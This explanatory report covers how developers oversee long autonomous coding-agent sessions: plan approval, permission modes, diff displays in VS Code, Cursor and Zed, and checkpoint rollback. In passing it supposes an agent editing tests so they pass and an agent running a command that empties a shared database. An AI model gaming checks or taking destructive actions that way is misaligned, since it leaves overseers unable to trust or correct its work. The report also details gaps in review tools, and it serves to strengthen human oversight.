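# Human oversight of long autonomous coding sessions: diffs, inline review and rollback

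## What a long coding session asks of its supervisor

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and checks results in a loop until it judges a programming task done. Developers run agents in code editors, in terminals or on remote servers. Earlier AI assistants suggested a few lines at a time, and the developer accepted or rejected each suggestion while typing. An agent works through a whole task before it hands anything back, and in 2026 some tasks began to take more than a day. During such a session, the developer mostly supervises by reading displays of what changed, answering requests for permission and undoing what went wrong.

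### One task through the loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent, the harness provides file access, command execution, permission checks, memory, and the loop that chains actions together. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

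Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a small job. A developer types "fix the failing tests" (tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as intended). The agent runs the tests to see which fail, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. It repeats this until every test passes, then stops and reports. Larger jobs add a plan at the start and record-keeping along the way. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes the cycle of OpenAI's agent Codex as plan, edit, run tools, observe the results, repair failures, update the status notes, and repeat.

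The loop ends when the agent judges that its work is done. In an example from Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, a developer asks for a "like" button, and the agent edits the code, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works". The developer then checks it by hand and writes the next request. Passing tests are evidence only about the behaviour they cover, and an agent with permission to edit files can usually edit the tests too.

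A session is one continuing conversation with an agent, which the developer can often close and resume later. A turn is the agent's work between two human messages, and it may contain one action or thousands. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, uses the same boundary to measure how long agents work alone. A diff shows the lines added and removed between two versions of a file. A repository is a shared store for a team's code, with a history of every version. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the repository, usually after someone has reviewed them. A permission prompt is a request for the person to allow one action, such as a shell command, before it runs.

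Long sessions are also harder to supervise because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a session exceeds that limit, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the session. A developer who said at the outset "do not touch the payment code" may, ten hours later, be supervising an agent that no longer has that instruction in its context. The usual remedy is to put standing rules in a file. Choi kept the specification, the plan, the working instructions and a running log in four separate files for the agent to consult, and used the log to catch up after hours away. Because the agent wrote the log, the supervisor needs to check it too.

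### How long the runs have become

The code editor company Cursor opened "long-running agents" to its higher-paying customers in February 2026. In the early trial, these agents "commonly ran for more than a day", according to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*. One built a chat platform in 36 hours, another turned a web application into a mobile one in 30, and a third reworked a login and access-rights system in 25. Zack Jackson, an infrastructure architect at the software project Rspack, said he started a 52-hour task that he didn't have to watch over and came back to a 151,000-line pull request.

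That is about 2,900 lines for every hour the agent ran. Someone reading one line per second without pausing would need 42 hours to read them all. The figure comes from a customer's remark in a product announcement, and Cursor gives no breakdown of the lines. A change of that size can include files that a tool generated or moved. Even if most of the lines were in such files, the rest would be far more than most people could read carefully in a day.

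Cursor also found that the long-running agents produced much larger pull requests than its other agents, and that developers merged them at comparable rates. The company presents this as a sign of quality, and it may be, but the same result would appear if reviewers checked each line less carefully in larger pull requests.

Longer runs followed, or had already happened in research settings. Cursor's experimental system had worked on a web browser for a week, with thousands of agents making most of the changes. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* notes that nobody intended the browser for outside use and that the company expected imperfections in the code. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a run of several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing that produced a playable shooting game. In August the software company Asana described using up to four Codex agents,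 running through the day and overnight, to replace an outdated testing library over two calendar weeks. Its *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) prints the full five-sentence instruction. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model released in November, advertises engineering work that goes on "for days", with a lead agent handing out parts of the job to hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

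The longest of these continuous efforts produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reported in 2026 that dozens of Claude agents worked on it for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the programming language Lean, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. A person could not have supervised that by reading diffs, but did not need to, because Lean checks every step of a proof mechanically and a separate program confirmed that the theorem proved was the one intended. Ordinary software seldom has such a checker. Asana's project had a partial one, since its engineers could check with a simple search whether the old library was gone and could run the converted tests. The work also came in many small, similar pieces that a person could review one at a time. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, distinguishes how hard a task a model can manage from how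 long an agent process keeps running. The distinction matters to a supervisor because two weeks of repetitive conversions may be easier to check than one day of redesign.

Sessions on this scale remain uncommon, though they are growing more frequent. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted under about 45 seconds in the figures that Anthropic published for the months up to January 2026. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex agent turns running for 2.5 hours a day in June. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day. The measure adds up agents working at the same time, so this is equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock. OpenAI's staff are unusually heavy users. Outside the company, about two thirds of Codex users never had two turns running at once during the week studied. But the share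 of individual users who handed over at least one task worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time had risen nearly tenfold since January.

People disagree about whether the results should be merged. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026), Dex Horthy of HumanLayer argues that coding agents left unattended still turn healthy codebases into ones that nobody can maintain. If he is right, the damage accumulates across many individually acceptable changes, and a reviewer who looks at one diff at a time will have trouble seeing it.

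### Before, during and after the work

A person can intervene before the agent starts, while it works, or once it has finished.

The plan is the supervisor's main tool before work starts. Cursor's long-running agents propose a plan and wait for approval because, according to Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents*, a slightly wrong assumption early on can grow into an entirely wrong solution by the end. Drift, the gap between what the developer asked for and what the agent's changes do, is easiest to catch in a plan, because a page of text takes minutes to read and the agent has not changed anything yet. But the developer has approved only a description of the work, and the agent can still depart from it or meet a problem that the plan does not cover.

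While the agent works, the developer can interrupt it or answer its prompts. In Claude Code, pressing the escape key stops the agent at once, while a typed correction waits until the commands in progress have finished. OpenAI's Codex has a command that sets a lasting goal, which it can pursue for several hours without input, and other commands to pause, resume or clear that goal. These controls work only if someone is there to use them. A permission prompt makes the agent stop and wait for an answer, which is awkward for long runs because an agent that reaches a prompt overnight sits idle until morning.

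Developers therefore tend to remove approval prompts from the longest sessions. Choi gave Codex "full access" for a 25-hour run that produced about 30,000 lines, which was reasonable because the repository was empty and there was nothing to damage. Claude Code offers several modes, from a manual one that asks before every file edit and shell command to an automatic one in which a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. In recent versions the automatic mode is the default for interactive sessions, so a developer who doesn't change the settings leaves most of the supervision during the work to software.

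The supervisor is left to check the work afterward, using diffs, pull requests and rollback (returning files or other state to an earlier version). According to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026), Asana's engineers looked in each morning and evening to review progress and open pull requests, and an engineer reviewed every proposed change. Holloran's *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026) describes a similar routine on a smaller scale. Five times a day, a computer starts an unattended session on eight of the developer's repositories. The agent opens pull requests, and Holloran reviews and merges them. In both cases, no change enters the shared code until a person approves it, however long the agent has been working.

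### Code review and action approval

That gate controls the code but not the agent's actions while writing it. The two are easy to confuse because the same person often oversees both in the same window.

Code review, which checks what the agent wrote, and action approval, which decides what it may do, catch different failures. Suppose an agent, trying to get a test to pass, runs a command that empties a database the tests share with a live service. Even a careful code reviewer would miss this, because deleting records changes no code and the diff may be flawless. Now suppose the agent writes a login check that accepts expired passwords. It only opened a file in the project, edited it and ran the tests, which are all harmless actions, so no permission prompt would have given the developer reason to refuse.

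The two tasks also differ in timing. A reviewer can leave a pull request until Monday with no consequence except delay, but approval has to come before the action because some actions cannot be undone. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them, but Anthropic notes that these cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments, and refers users to permission settings for those.

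Giving the agent permission to act sometimes overlaps with reviewing its code. When Claude Code runs in manual mode and asks before editing a file, the developer's answer settles both whether the agent may write there and whether the text is acceptable. The two also overlap when the agent runs code. Anthropic suggests letting the agent run trusted commands such as "npm test" without asking. That command runs whatever tests the project contains, including any the agent has just written, so a developer who has approved the command has in effect approved code that nobody has read.

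A sandbox reduces this exposure. OpenAI describes two separate layers in Codex. The sandbox sets what commands can technically do, such as where they can write and whether they can reach the network, and the approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. Unlike the approval policy, the sandbox protects equally well when the supervisor is tired or distracted.

### What makes oversight effective

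A person who clicks "approve" is nominally overseeing the agent, but this may not reduce any risk. The fullest account of what effective oversight requires comes from outside software engineering. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, treats risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

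- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks this power, and so does anyone whose options are only apparent, such as a person with a broken stop button.
- Epistemic access: the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about.
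- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through with it. This requires a sound state of mind and the ability to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and weighs that aim properly against the interests of users and others.

Diffs give supervisors some epistemic access by showing which lines changed, but they omit the commands the agent ran. Rollback gives supervisors some causal power by letting them reverse changes, to the extent that the tool has recorded the earlier state. Attention affects self-control, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

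All four conditions are necessary, so having more of one does not make up for lacking another. The developer who comes back to 151,000 lines has ample causal power over the code, since declining the pull request keeps every line out, but has little knowledge on which to base that decision. If a command wiped a remote database in the thirtieth hour, the session log may record exactly what happened, but the developer can no longer prevent it.

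The account treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and, by design, does not settle how much is enough in a given setting. An overseer needs to know only enough to achieve the relevant objectives. That may be very little for a prototype in an empty repository and is presumably much more for a payment system, but the theory does not specify how many lines a reviewer must have understood.

On the definition that Sterz and colleagues adopt, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. It is therefore doubtful that a developer who merges a change without the means to understand it is fully responsible for it, whatever the merge record shows. People in that position also seem to feel less responsible. In an experiment on the oversight of a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected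 to the crash that followed, than participants who had one. This finding is not direct evidence about how many errors people catch.

Sterz and colleagues argue that role conflicts can keep a supervisor from meeting the condition of fitting intentions. Their example is a manager who must hire the best candidates while also checking the hiring system for unfairness. Few developers want their software to fail, but those supervising an agent often face a similar conflict. The person who checks the pull request for hidden faults is frequently the one who asked for the feature, has promised it by Friday and would have to start the agent again if they rejected the work.

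## How editors show an agent's changes for review

Even a supervisor with no stake in the feature can judge only what the editor displays. Most editors show an agent's work as diffs, but they differ in which two versions they compare and what they do with changes the developer ignores.

### How a program computes a diff

A diff program compares two versions of a file line by line. It looks for their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, even if other lines come between them. It marks the remaining lines in the old version as removed and those in the new version as added. *Diff Review*, from the documentation for a smaller coding assistant called CodeBuddy, describes this method, and many other tools use variants of it.

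The program can build up the answer from the top of both files. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i lines of the old version and the first j lines of the new one, with L(i, j) = 0 when i or j is zero. If old line i and new line j are identical, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1. If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1). The program then works backward from the final value to recover the matching lines. If the old version has m lines, the new one has n and the longest common subsequence has k, the diff contains m − k removals and n − k additions.

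Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop deleting old customer records. The agent edits a four-line settings file, and the diff reads:

```
  # Customer records
  BACKUP_HOUR = 2
- KEEP_DAYS = 30
+ KEEP_DAYS = 0
  LOG_LEVEL = "info"
```

Three of the four lines match, leaving one removal and one addition, because the method has no separate category for an altered line. In a longer file, the display would leave out most of the unchanged text. CodeBuddy, for instance, groups neighbouring changes into a block, or hunk, and surrounds each change with three lines of context.

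The edit looks right, since a zero in a settings file often means "off". But another file, which the agent left alone, contains the nightly cleanup:

```
if record.age_in_days >= KEEP_DAYS:
    record.delete()
```

Changing the setting from 30 to 0 makes this code delete every record, instead of only those at least 30 days old. The diff shows the edit but not the line that makes it dangerous. Showing more lines around the edit would not help, since they would also come from the settings file. Even a diff that compares the structure of programs instead of their text would leave out the cleanup code, which is the same in both versions. To catch the fault, a reviewer has to search the project for other uses of KEEP_DAYS.

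Line counts are a poor guide to this kind of risk. The dangerous edit above counts as one line added and one removed. Because a common subsequence has to keep lines in order, moving a 300-line function to the bottom of its file can count as 300 lines added and 300 removed, even though the program may behave as before.

Editors display an agent's changes in two main ways. An inline view stacks removed and added lines in a single column, usually in red and green, while a side-by-side view places the old version next to the new one. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, offers both, and its automatic setting switches to the inline view when the window is too narrow for two columns, according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*. A separate setting controls whether long lines wrap. If they don't, they run past the edge of the window, and a reviewer who doesn't scroll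 sideways can miss a change there.

### From single suggestions to finished sets

Developers accepted single suggestions by pressing Tab, so review and acceptance were almost the same act. In October 2024, GitHub (2024) announced multi-file editing in VS Code for Copilot, its AI assistant. A typed request, such as adding a navigation bar to every page, could now change many files, but the developer first chose which files Copilot would work on.

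Agent mode reached ordinary VS Code users in early 2025. The agent now found the relevant files itself, so developers might not know which ones it had edited until they saw the list of changed files. In the same release, GitHub renamed the review buttons "Keep" and "Undo" and made the editor open the next file after each decision.

By May 2026, VS Code had a preview of a separate Agents window, which GitHub (2026) described as focused on "completing tasks rather than editing code". Updates in July gave the window a more compact diff and counts of added and removed lines for each file (GitHub, 2026). These features help reviewers get through a large set of changes faster, but do little to help them understand what an unfamiliar file is for.

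### Keep, Undo and edits already on disk

VS Code can run agents from several companies, and its review controls depend on the agent and on where it runs.

| Setup in VS Code | What the developer reviews | Where the changes are by then |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in the editor window | Pending edits, with Keep and Undo; diffs are also available | In the project folder |
| Claude or Codex in the editor window | Diffs of saved changes | In the project folder |
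| Agents window | Diffs in a "Changes" view | In the project folder or an isolated copy of it |
| Cloud session | Diffs in a pull request | On a remote branch |

An older way of running agents, the Local harness, also uses pending edits, but Microsoft will remove it in February 2027.

When Copilot edits files in the editor window, the chat panel lists them. The editor highlights each change in an open file, and the developer can move between changes with up and down arrows. Each change has its own Keep and Undo buttons, and other buttons keep or undo all the changes in one file or in every file. After each decision, the editor jumps to the next pending change unless the developer turns this off.

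The agent's edits are already on disk when the developer reviews them, so Keep only clears the highlighting, while Undo restores the old text. If the developer runs the application or its tests before reviewing the edits, the changed code runs. A local server that reloads whenever a file changes may run it within seconds. Review at this stage can still prevent a bad change from reaching the shared code, but it comes too late to stop the change from taking effect on the developer's machine.

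Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether an agent's edits are saved before the user accepts them. Visual Studio Code's tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says that the edits "are not saved until you explicitly accept them". The newer, more detailed guide contradicts this and is safer to rely on. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, a user of Antigravity, Google's agent-based editor, was confused about the same issue. A reply said that accepting a change integrates it into the file. The user objected that the change was already there, and that a commit (a recorded version in Git, the usual version-control program) would include it whether or not anyone had accepted it.

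If the user is right, ignoring a pending edit has much the same effect as keeping it. VS Code also keeps pending edits automatically when a developer "stages" the corresponding changes, which means selecting them for inclusion in a commit. This routine Git step therefore clears the marks that showed which edits still needed review.

When an agent gets nine changes right and one wrong, the tutorial recommends using the finest controls to keep the nine and undo the one. This works if the changes are independent. But if the agent has added an argument to a function in one file and updated the code that calls it in four others, undoing the first edit breaks the other four. Any tests the agent ran covered the full set of changes, so a partial undo leaves an untested combination. Undo also leaves the agent's account of the edit in the conversation. The developer may need to tell the agent what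 was undone and why, so that it doesn't build on code that is no longer there.

The developer can keep all the changes with one click, which the tutorial suggests doing when they trust the output. This also keeps changes in files they never opened, and afterward the list doesn't distinguish those files from the ones they read closely.

In the Local harness, a developer can set VS Code to keep pending edits automatically after a delay, without a click, and can stop the countdown by hovering over the controls. Visual Studio Code's *AI settings reference* gives the default delay as zero, which turns the feature off. The edits are on disk from the start, so the timer adds no new code. When it runs out, the developer loses the highlighting and the easy Undo, even if they haven't seen the changes yet. The guide tells people who keep edits automatically to review them before committing, which leaves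 all the review to the final diff.

### Diffs, reviewed marks and comments

Claude and Codex sessions have no Keep or Undo buttons for individual edits. In the editor window, a small label above the chat box shows how many files and lines changed, and clicking it opens a single scrolling diff of all the changed files. The Agents window also opens this combined view by default, though a setting limits it to one file at a time. To reject a change there, the user has to revert it through Git, edit the file by hand or ask the agent to undo it.

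The isolated copies in the table, which Git calls worktrees, matter more to a supervisor than the choice of view. An agent working in a worktree still saves its edits to disk before review, but the developer's own copy of the project stays unchanged. Since July, all three agents have been able to start in a worktree. A cloud session isolates the edits further by keeping them on a branch that isn't on the developer's machine until the developer fetches it.

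For a long list of files, the Agents window has a "Mark as Reviewed" button. The mark clears if the agent or the developer changes the file again, so an early approval doesn't carry over to later edits. In a session that lasts for hours, the developer may have to read the same file several times as the agent returns to it. The mark also depends only on changes to that file. Suppose the settings file in the earlier example was correct when the developer marked it, and the agent then rewrote the cleanup code so that zero meant "delete everything". The settings file would keep its mark, although its effect had reversed.

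The reviewer can also comment on the code in the same window. They select lines in the diff, type a comment, do the same elsewhere, and then submit all the comments together. The agent makes the requested edits and resolves each comment, which removes it from the diff. Because the agent decides when a comment is resolved, a careful reviewer needs a separate record of what they asked for.

An experimental option publishes comments to the pull request on GitHub instead, where colleagues can read them. It allows comments only on lines in the pull request's diff, so a reviewer who had spotted the cleanup problem could comment on the setting but not on the line that deletes the records.

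In Copilot sessions, the developer can also use a feature called Rubber Duck to have a different model review the work. That model can read the work but not change it. The harness then summarizes the critique and decides how to act on it, so the developer may see the criticism only after the system under review has condensed it.

### Approval before a file changes

VS Code has one setting that makes the developer look at an edit before the agent saves it. The setting lists file name patterns, and when the agent tries to edit a matching file, the editor shows the diff and waits for approval. GitHub (2025) introduced it to Copilot users in September 2025. The example in the current guide requires approval only for edits to the editor's own configuration and to ".env" files, which often hold passwords and access keys.

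According to the settings reference, the list is empty by default, so a team that wants this protection has to choose which files it covers. A pattern that matches three files may interrupt a day-long session once or not at all, but one that matches the whole project would bring back the constant prompts that long sessions are meant to avoid.

The rule applies to the agent's editing tools, but an agent can also change a file with a shell command, which falls under separate rules. By default, VS Code asks for approval when it detects a command writing to files outside the project folder. A ".env" file is usually inside that folder, so whether the developer sees a command before it changes the file depends on the settings for approving commands automatically.

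### Choosing the starting point

A diff's contents depend on which earlier version the files are compared with. After ten turns, a developer may want to see the last turn's changes, everything since the last review or everything since the work began. OpenAI's Codex app compares the files with the last commit by default, but the reviewer can switch to the whole branch or the latest turn alone. Microsoft's Visual Studio offers a diff for each step the agent took and another for all changes since the developer last pressed Keep or Undo, according to *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode*.

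In this arrangement, pressing Keep both approves changes and sets a new starting point. Anuj_Rajput, a Cursor user, reported in *Cursor chat is not giving the keep button similar to vscode* (2026) that after several tasks in one session, Cursor's review panel still contained the changes from all of them, which made the newest hard to pick out. Cursor replied that a setting brings back the Keep button. The user turned it on but found that files stayed in the list even after pressing Keep.

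Reviewing an agent's changes turn by turn keeps each diff short, but a fault that builds up across turns may not stand out in any single diff. The cumulative diff contains the whole fault but is the longest to read.

### How Cursor and Zed do it now

In 2025, Cursor asked developers to review changes after the agent finished. Its documentation from that year describes a bar for accepting or rejecting each file, and a way to reject unwanted lines before accepting the rest. *Meet the new Cursor* (Truell and Asif, April 2026) announced an interface built around agents, with a simpler diff view from which developers can go on to commit the work and manage pull requests.

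Cursor's new interface, the Agents Window, opens by default. In a reply to *When using 'Agents Window', should Approve/Undo diffs be visible and actionable*, Cursor explained that people can stage, unstage or revert whole files there, but review individual changes in the older Editor Window. That review also requires a setting named Inline Diffs. When a user asked where the buttons had gone in *(Almost) everything to do with Inline Diffs is gone from latest Cursor*, a reply explained that with the setting off, Cursor immediately keeps every change and shows no review controls. According to a reply in *Cursor no longer highlights modified files*, a pop-up after the upgrade offers to "Enable auto-keep", and one click on it turns Inline Diffs off, so some developers may have given up review of individual changes without realizing it.

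In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, a customer complained that Cursor showed a single button labelled "Review +1181 -413" instead of letting them decide on each change. Cursor replied that the default had shifted toward reviewing a whole session, and suggested turning off Auto-Run so that the agent would ask before applying changes. But in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, Cursor told Akrm_Al-Hakimi that Auto-Run controls only terminal commands and calls to outside tools, and that the agent edits files directly whether it is on or off. If so, a supervisor who followed the first reply could wrongly believe that the agent will ask before editing files. Requesting a trivial edit with Auto-Run off and then checking the file would show whether it does.

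Zed, another code editor, still lets the developer accept or reject each hunk separately. Zed's *Agent Panel* describes one tab that gathers all the agent's changes, where the developer can also accept or reject the entire set. The same buttons appear in individual files unless the developer turns them off. Zed can also follow the agent, opening each file as the agent reads or edits it, which suits a five-minute task better than an overnight one. As in VS Code, an action in Git can end the review, because Zed removes the controls for any changes the developer commits.

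### Changes missing from the list

VS Code's list of pending edits covers only changes that the agent makes with supported editing tools. If the agent runs a terminal command that replaces a word in 200 files, or a script that generates new files, none of those changes appear in the list. The developer can accept or reject every item on the list without seeing any sign that changes are missing. One command is quicker than 200 separate edits, so the broadest changes may be the most likely to be missing from the list. The guide advises checking Git's list of changed files before committing.

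Cursor's list of changes has been incomplete for a different reason, a bug. In February 2026, jovanvel reported in *Only some diffs are shown whhen agent makes changes* that the editor highlighted only the first of several edits, and dozens of users endorsed the report. Cursor confirmed in *Cursor's Agent automatic apply changes to my files* that the program applied the remaining edits without highlighting them, and that the review panel did not show them either.

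A related fault was still present in the summer. In *Chat review UI omits some Agent-edited files*, SimonDucak reported that an agent had edited five files but the list showed only four, which nearly led to an incomplete pull request. Cursor replied that it builds the list from the changes its review panel is tracking, not from a record of everything the agent wrote. If a file still has an unreviewed change from an earlier turn, a new edit to it may not register, and the file can drop off the list. The user in *List of changed files is missing entries* had seen only two of three changed files listed for the same reason.

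Individual bug reports cannot establish how often this happens, and a later version may fix it. But Cursor says the list becomes less reliable as unreviewed changes pile up, as they can in long sessions, so the developers who put off review the longest are the most exposed. As a workaround, Cursor suggests keeping or undoing everything pending before each new request, or committing it and closing the review. Someone who does that mainly to keep the list accurate will press Keep on code they have not read.

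In both editors, the remedy is to check Git for changes, as SimonDucak now does after every run. Git compares the files themselves, so it detects changes regardless of which tool made them. However, it skips ignored files, which commonly include ".env". If an agent uses a shell command to change the database address in that file, the edit appears in neither VS Code's pending list nor Git's list of changes, and the next test run may connect to the wrong database.

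## What checkpoints and rollback can restore

Recovering the old ".env" file may be as hard as noticing that it changed. Git keeps no copy of a file it ignores, and an editor can undo only the edits it recorded. Most coding tools now supplement Git with checkpoints, which are automatic snapshots of files, and often of the conversation, that the developer can restore. What a checkpoint can restore depends on what the tool copied and when.

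### How the snapshots work

Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the developer sends a prompt. During the following turn, it backs up each file before its editing tools change it. A rewind restores the old contents and deletes any files those tools have created since, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. The checkpoints remain if the developer closes and resumes the session. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic warns that a rewind after that can fail with the message "No files were restored".

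VS Code similarly takes a snapshot of the project files that a request affects before processing it. Cursor stores its snapshots on the developer's machine, separately from Git, and deletes old ones automatically. According to Cursor's 2025 documentation, they cover the agent's changes but not the developer's own. The 2026 version still creates a checkpoint for every prompt that leads to code changes, according to a company reply in *Cursor 3*. Sessions in Cursor's cloud deliberately have no restore button because the changes happen on a remote machine, according to another reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*. A developer who sends an overnight job to the cloud therefore has to rely on Git.

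### Files, conversation or both

Claude Code's rewind menu lists every prompt in the session. For each one, the developer can restore the code, the conversation or both. The code options appear only if the editing tools changed something after that point. If the agent made all its changes through shell commands, the developer can restore only the conversation, even if those changes were extensive.

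Restoring a checkpoint in VS Code always reverts the files and removes the later conversation turns. To keep the conversation, a developer can instead undo pending edits or discard the changes through Git. In some sessions, the developer can also edit an earlier request. VS Code then reverts the file changes from that request onward and sends the new wording.

Whether to restore the conversation along with the files matters because the model works from the conversation's text. *Checkpoints*, a page in the documentation for the open-source coding agent Cline, recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was useful but the code broke, since the agent can then try something else with the failed attempt still in the conversation. If the agent misunderstood the request, it recommends restoring both the files and the conversation, which also removes the misunderstanding.

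*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has learned from what it has changed in the world, and argues that how far those changes can be reversed depends on the actions themselves. A rewind that treats the two as one can lead the agent to repeat an action. If an agent emails 300 customers, and the developer then restores both files and conversation and repeats the request, the agent has no record of the first mailing and may send a second. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, lists duplicated actions after a restart among the known failures.

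Removing the conversation also removes the agent's reports of the commands it ran, which are the first place to look for effects the restore did not undo. A careful developer copies the list of commands before restoring.

### Snapshots in a hidden Git repository

Some tools store checkpoints in a hidden, or "shadow", Git repository that is separate from the project's own history. Cline saves the state of the project there after every tool use, whether the agent edited a file or ran a command. Its snapshots therefore include changes that shell commands make to the project, which Claude Code's checkpoints miss.

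Tools that share this design differ in which files they save. Cline's snapshots include files that the project's Git repository doesn't track. Docker's *Snapshots*, about the company's agent, describes copying the project's ignore rules into the hidden repository, which would usually exclude ".env". Docker's agent also skips new files larger than 2 MiB and takes snapshots at the start and end of each turn. Its undo commands restore files but leave the conversation unchanged.

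Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, saves a snapshot along with the action it was about to take. After a restore, it proposes that action again, and the developer can run it, change it or ignore it. Checkpointing is off by default. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, deletes the hidden repository that holds its snapshots when a command-line session ends, so developers can't use it to undo a fault they find later. In Roo Code, restoring files and conversation together cannot be undone and overwrites any unsaved work.

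### One request, one restore point

Claude Code, VS Code and Cursor all tie checkpoints to the developer's requests, so the developers who check in least have the fewest restore points, even though they are the most likely to find unexpected changes. A developer who gives an agent one instruction at 9 a.m. and returns at 5 p.m. has one restore point, at 9 a.m., while one who sent a new message every 20 minutes would have 24.

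Cline saves a snapshot after every action, so a day's work might leave 4,000 restore points, and the developer has to find the last good one. If a test can detect the fault, and the fault stays in the code once introduced, the developer can test the middle snapshot, discard half the range and repeat. This takes at most 12 tests, because 2 to the power of 12 is 4,096. Git's bisect command automates this search through commits. Without such a test, the developer has to read diffs. Cline also warns that frequent snapshots can slow it down in very large repositories, and suggests considering turning them off if that happens.

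As a middle course, the developer can tell the agent at the start to make a Git commit after each completed step. The developer can then restore the code to its state after any step, or undo one step without undoing the rest.

### An early fault found late

Suppose an agent spends a day on a shop's billing software, working from one request sent at 9:00 and committing after each step:

```
09:40  1  Add invoice tests
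10:30  2  Rewrite price conversion   <- fault
12:10  3  Add discount codes
14:20  4  Redesign invoice page
16:50  5  Add tax report
```

In the second commit, the agent changes `round(price * 100)` to `int(price * 100)` in the function that converts prices to cents. The two expressions give different results for some prices, although they look equivalent. The computer stores 19.99 as a binary fraction slightly below 19.99, so multiplying it by 100 gives 1998.9999999999998. `int` drops everything after the decimal point, and the customer pays 19.98. The tests from the first commit still pass because they use only whole prices. At 17:00 the developer notices that some invoices are a cent short.

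| Action at 17:00 | Good work removed from the files |
|---|---|
| Restore the tool's 9:00 checkpoint | Everything from the day |
| Return the files to commit 1 | Commits 3, 4 and 5 |
| Reverse commit 2 with Git's revert command | Anything useful in commit 2 |
| Correct the faulty line | None |

All four remove the fault. After either of the first two, the developer can still retrieve the later work from Git, but only because the agent committed it. Without those commits, restoring the checkpoint to fix one word could destroy eight hours of work.

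Git's revert command adds a new commit that undoes an old one. It compares the files just before commit 2, just after it and now, then reverses commit 2's changes in the current version. If a later commit changed the same lines, Git stops so the developer can resolve the conflict. Like undoing a single edit, a clean revert can still break the program. If the tax report calls a function that commit 2 added, Git will remove the function without reporting a conflict, and the report will crash.

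Correcting the faulty line is best here, but the developer has to know which line is wrong. To do a full restore, they only need to know a time when everything worked, which may be why restoring is tempting late in the day.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested two ways to undo an agent's edit to a small text file after someone else had changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later change in all four versions of the test, while a three-way merge like Git's removed the agent's edit and kept the later change in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to decide. The four files differed only in character set and line endings, so the test shows how restoring a file can erase later work, but not how often developers lose work this way.

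The same researchers found a problem with a common Git shortcut, resetting a branch to the commit before the latest. If a colleague has committed since the agent did, the reset removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place.

### What a restore leaves behind

Checkpoints miss several kinds of change, and long sessions tend to produce more of each.

| Change | Checkpoints that miss it | Where to look instead |
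|---|---|---|
| Files changed by shell commands | Claude Code, VS Code | Git, if it had the earlier version |
| Edits by most subagents | Claude Code | Git |
| The developer's own edits | Cursor; Claude Code, unless the session also edited the file | Git |
| Edits from other sessions | Claude Code, with the same exception | Git |
| Files that are links to other files | Claude Code | A manual edit, or a request to the agent |
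| Database contents | Claude Code, VS Code | Database backups |
| Deployments | Claude Code, VS Code | The hosting service's controls |
| Emails, payments and other network requests | Claude Code, VS Code | A correction or refund, if one is possible |

The largest runs depend on subagents, so Claude Code's rewind may cover only a small part of such a run. The exception for files that both the developer and the agent edited can also undo the developer's work, because restoring an earlier copy of the whole file removes any fixes the developer has made by hand since that copy was saved.

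A partial restore can also leave files that don't work together. An agent might install a new version of a library with a shell command and then edit the code to suit it. Rewinding in Claude Code brings back the old code but leaves the new library in place, so the program may fail unexpectedly.

Checkpoints can also fail to restore files. In February 2026, Cursor confirmed that the bug that hid some of an agent's edits from its review panel also broke restoring. Cursor said in *Keep / Undo buttons missing and “Discard to checkpoint” not reverting changes* that when the diffs were missing, the chat looked reverted but the files stayed changed, so a developer would reasonably carry on as though the old code were back. One user reported losing valuable code. Cursor advised people to make a Git commit before each agent session and mentioned a recent fix for related problems.

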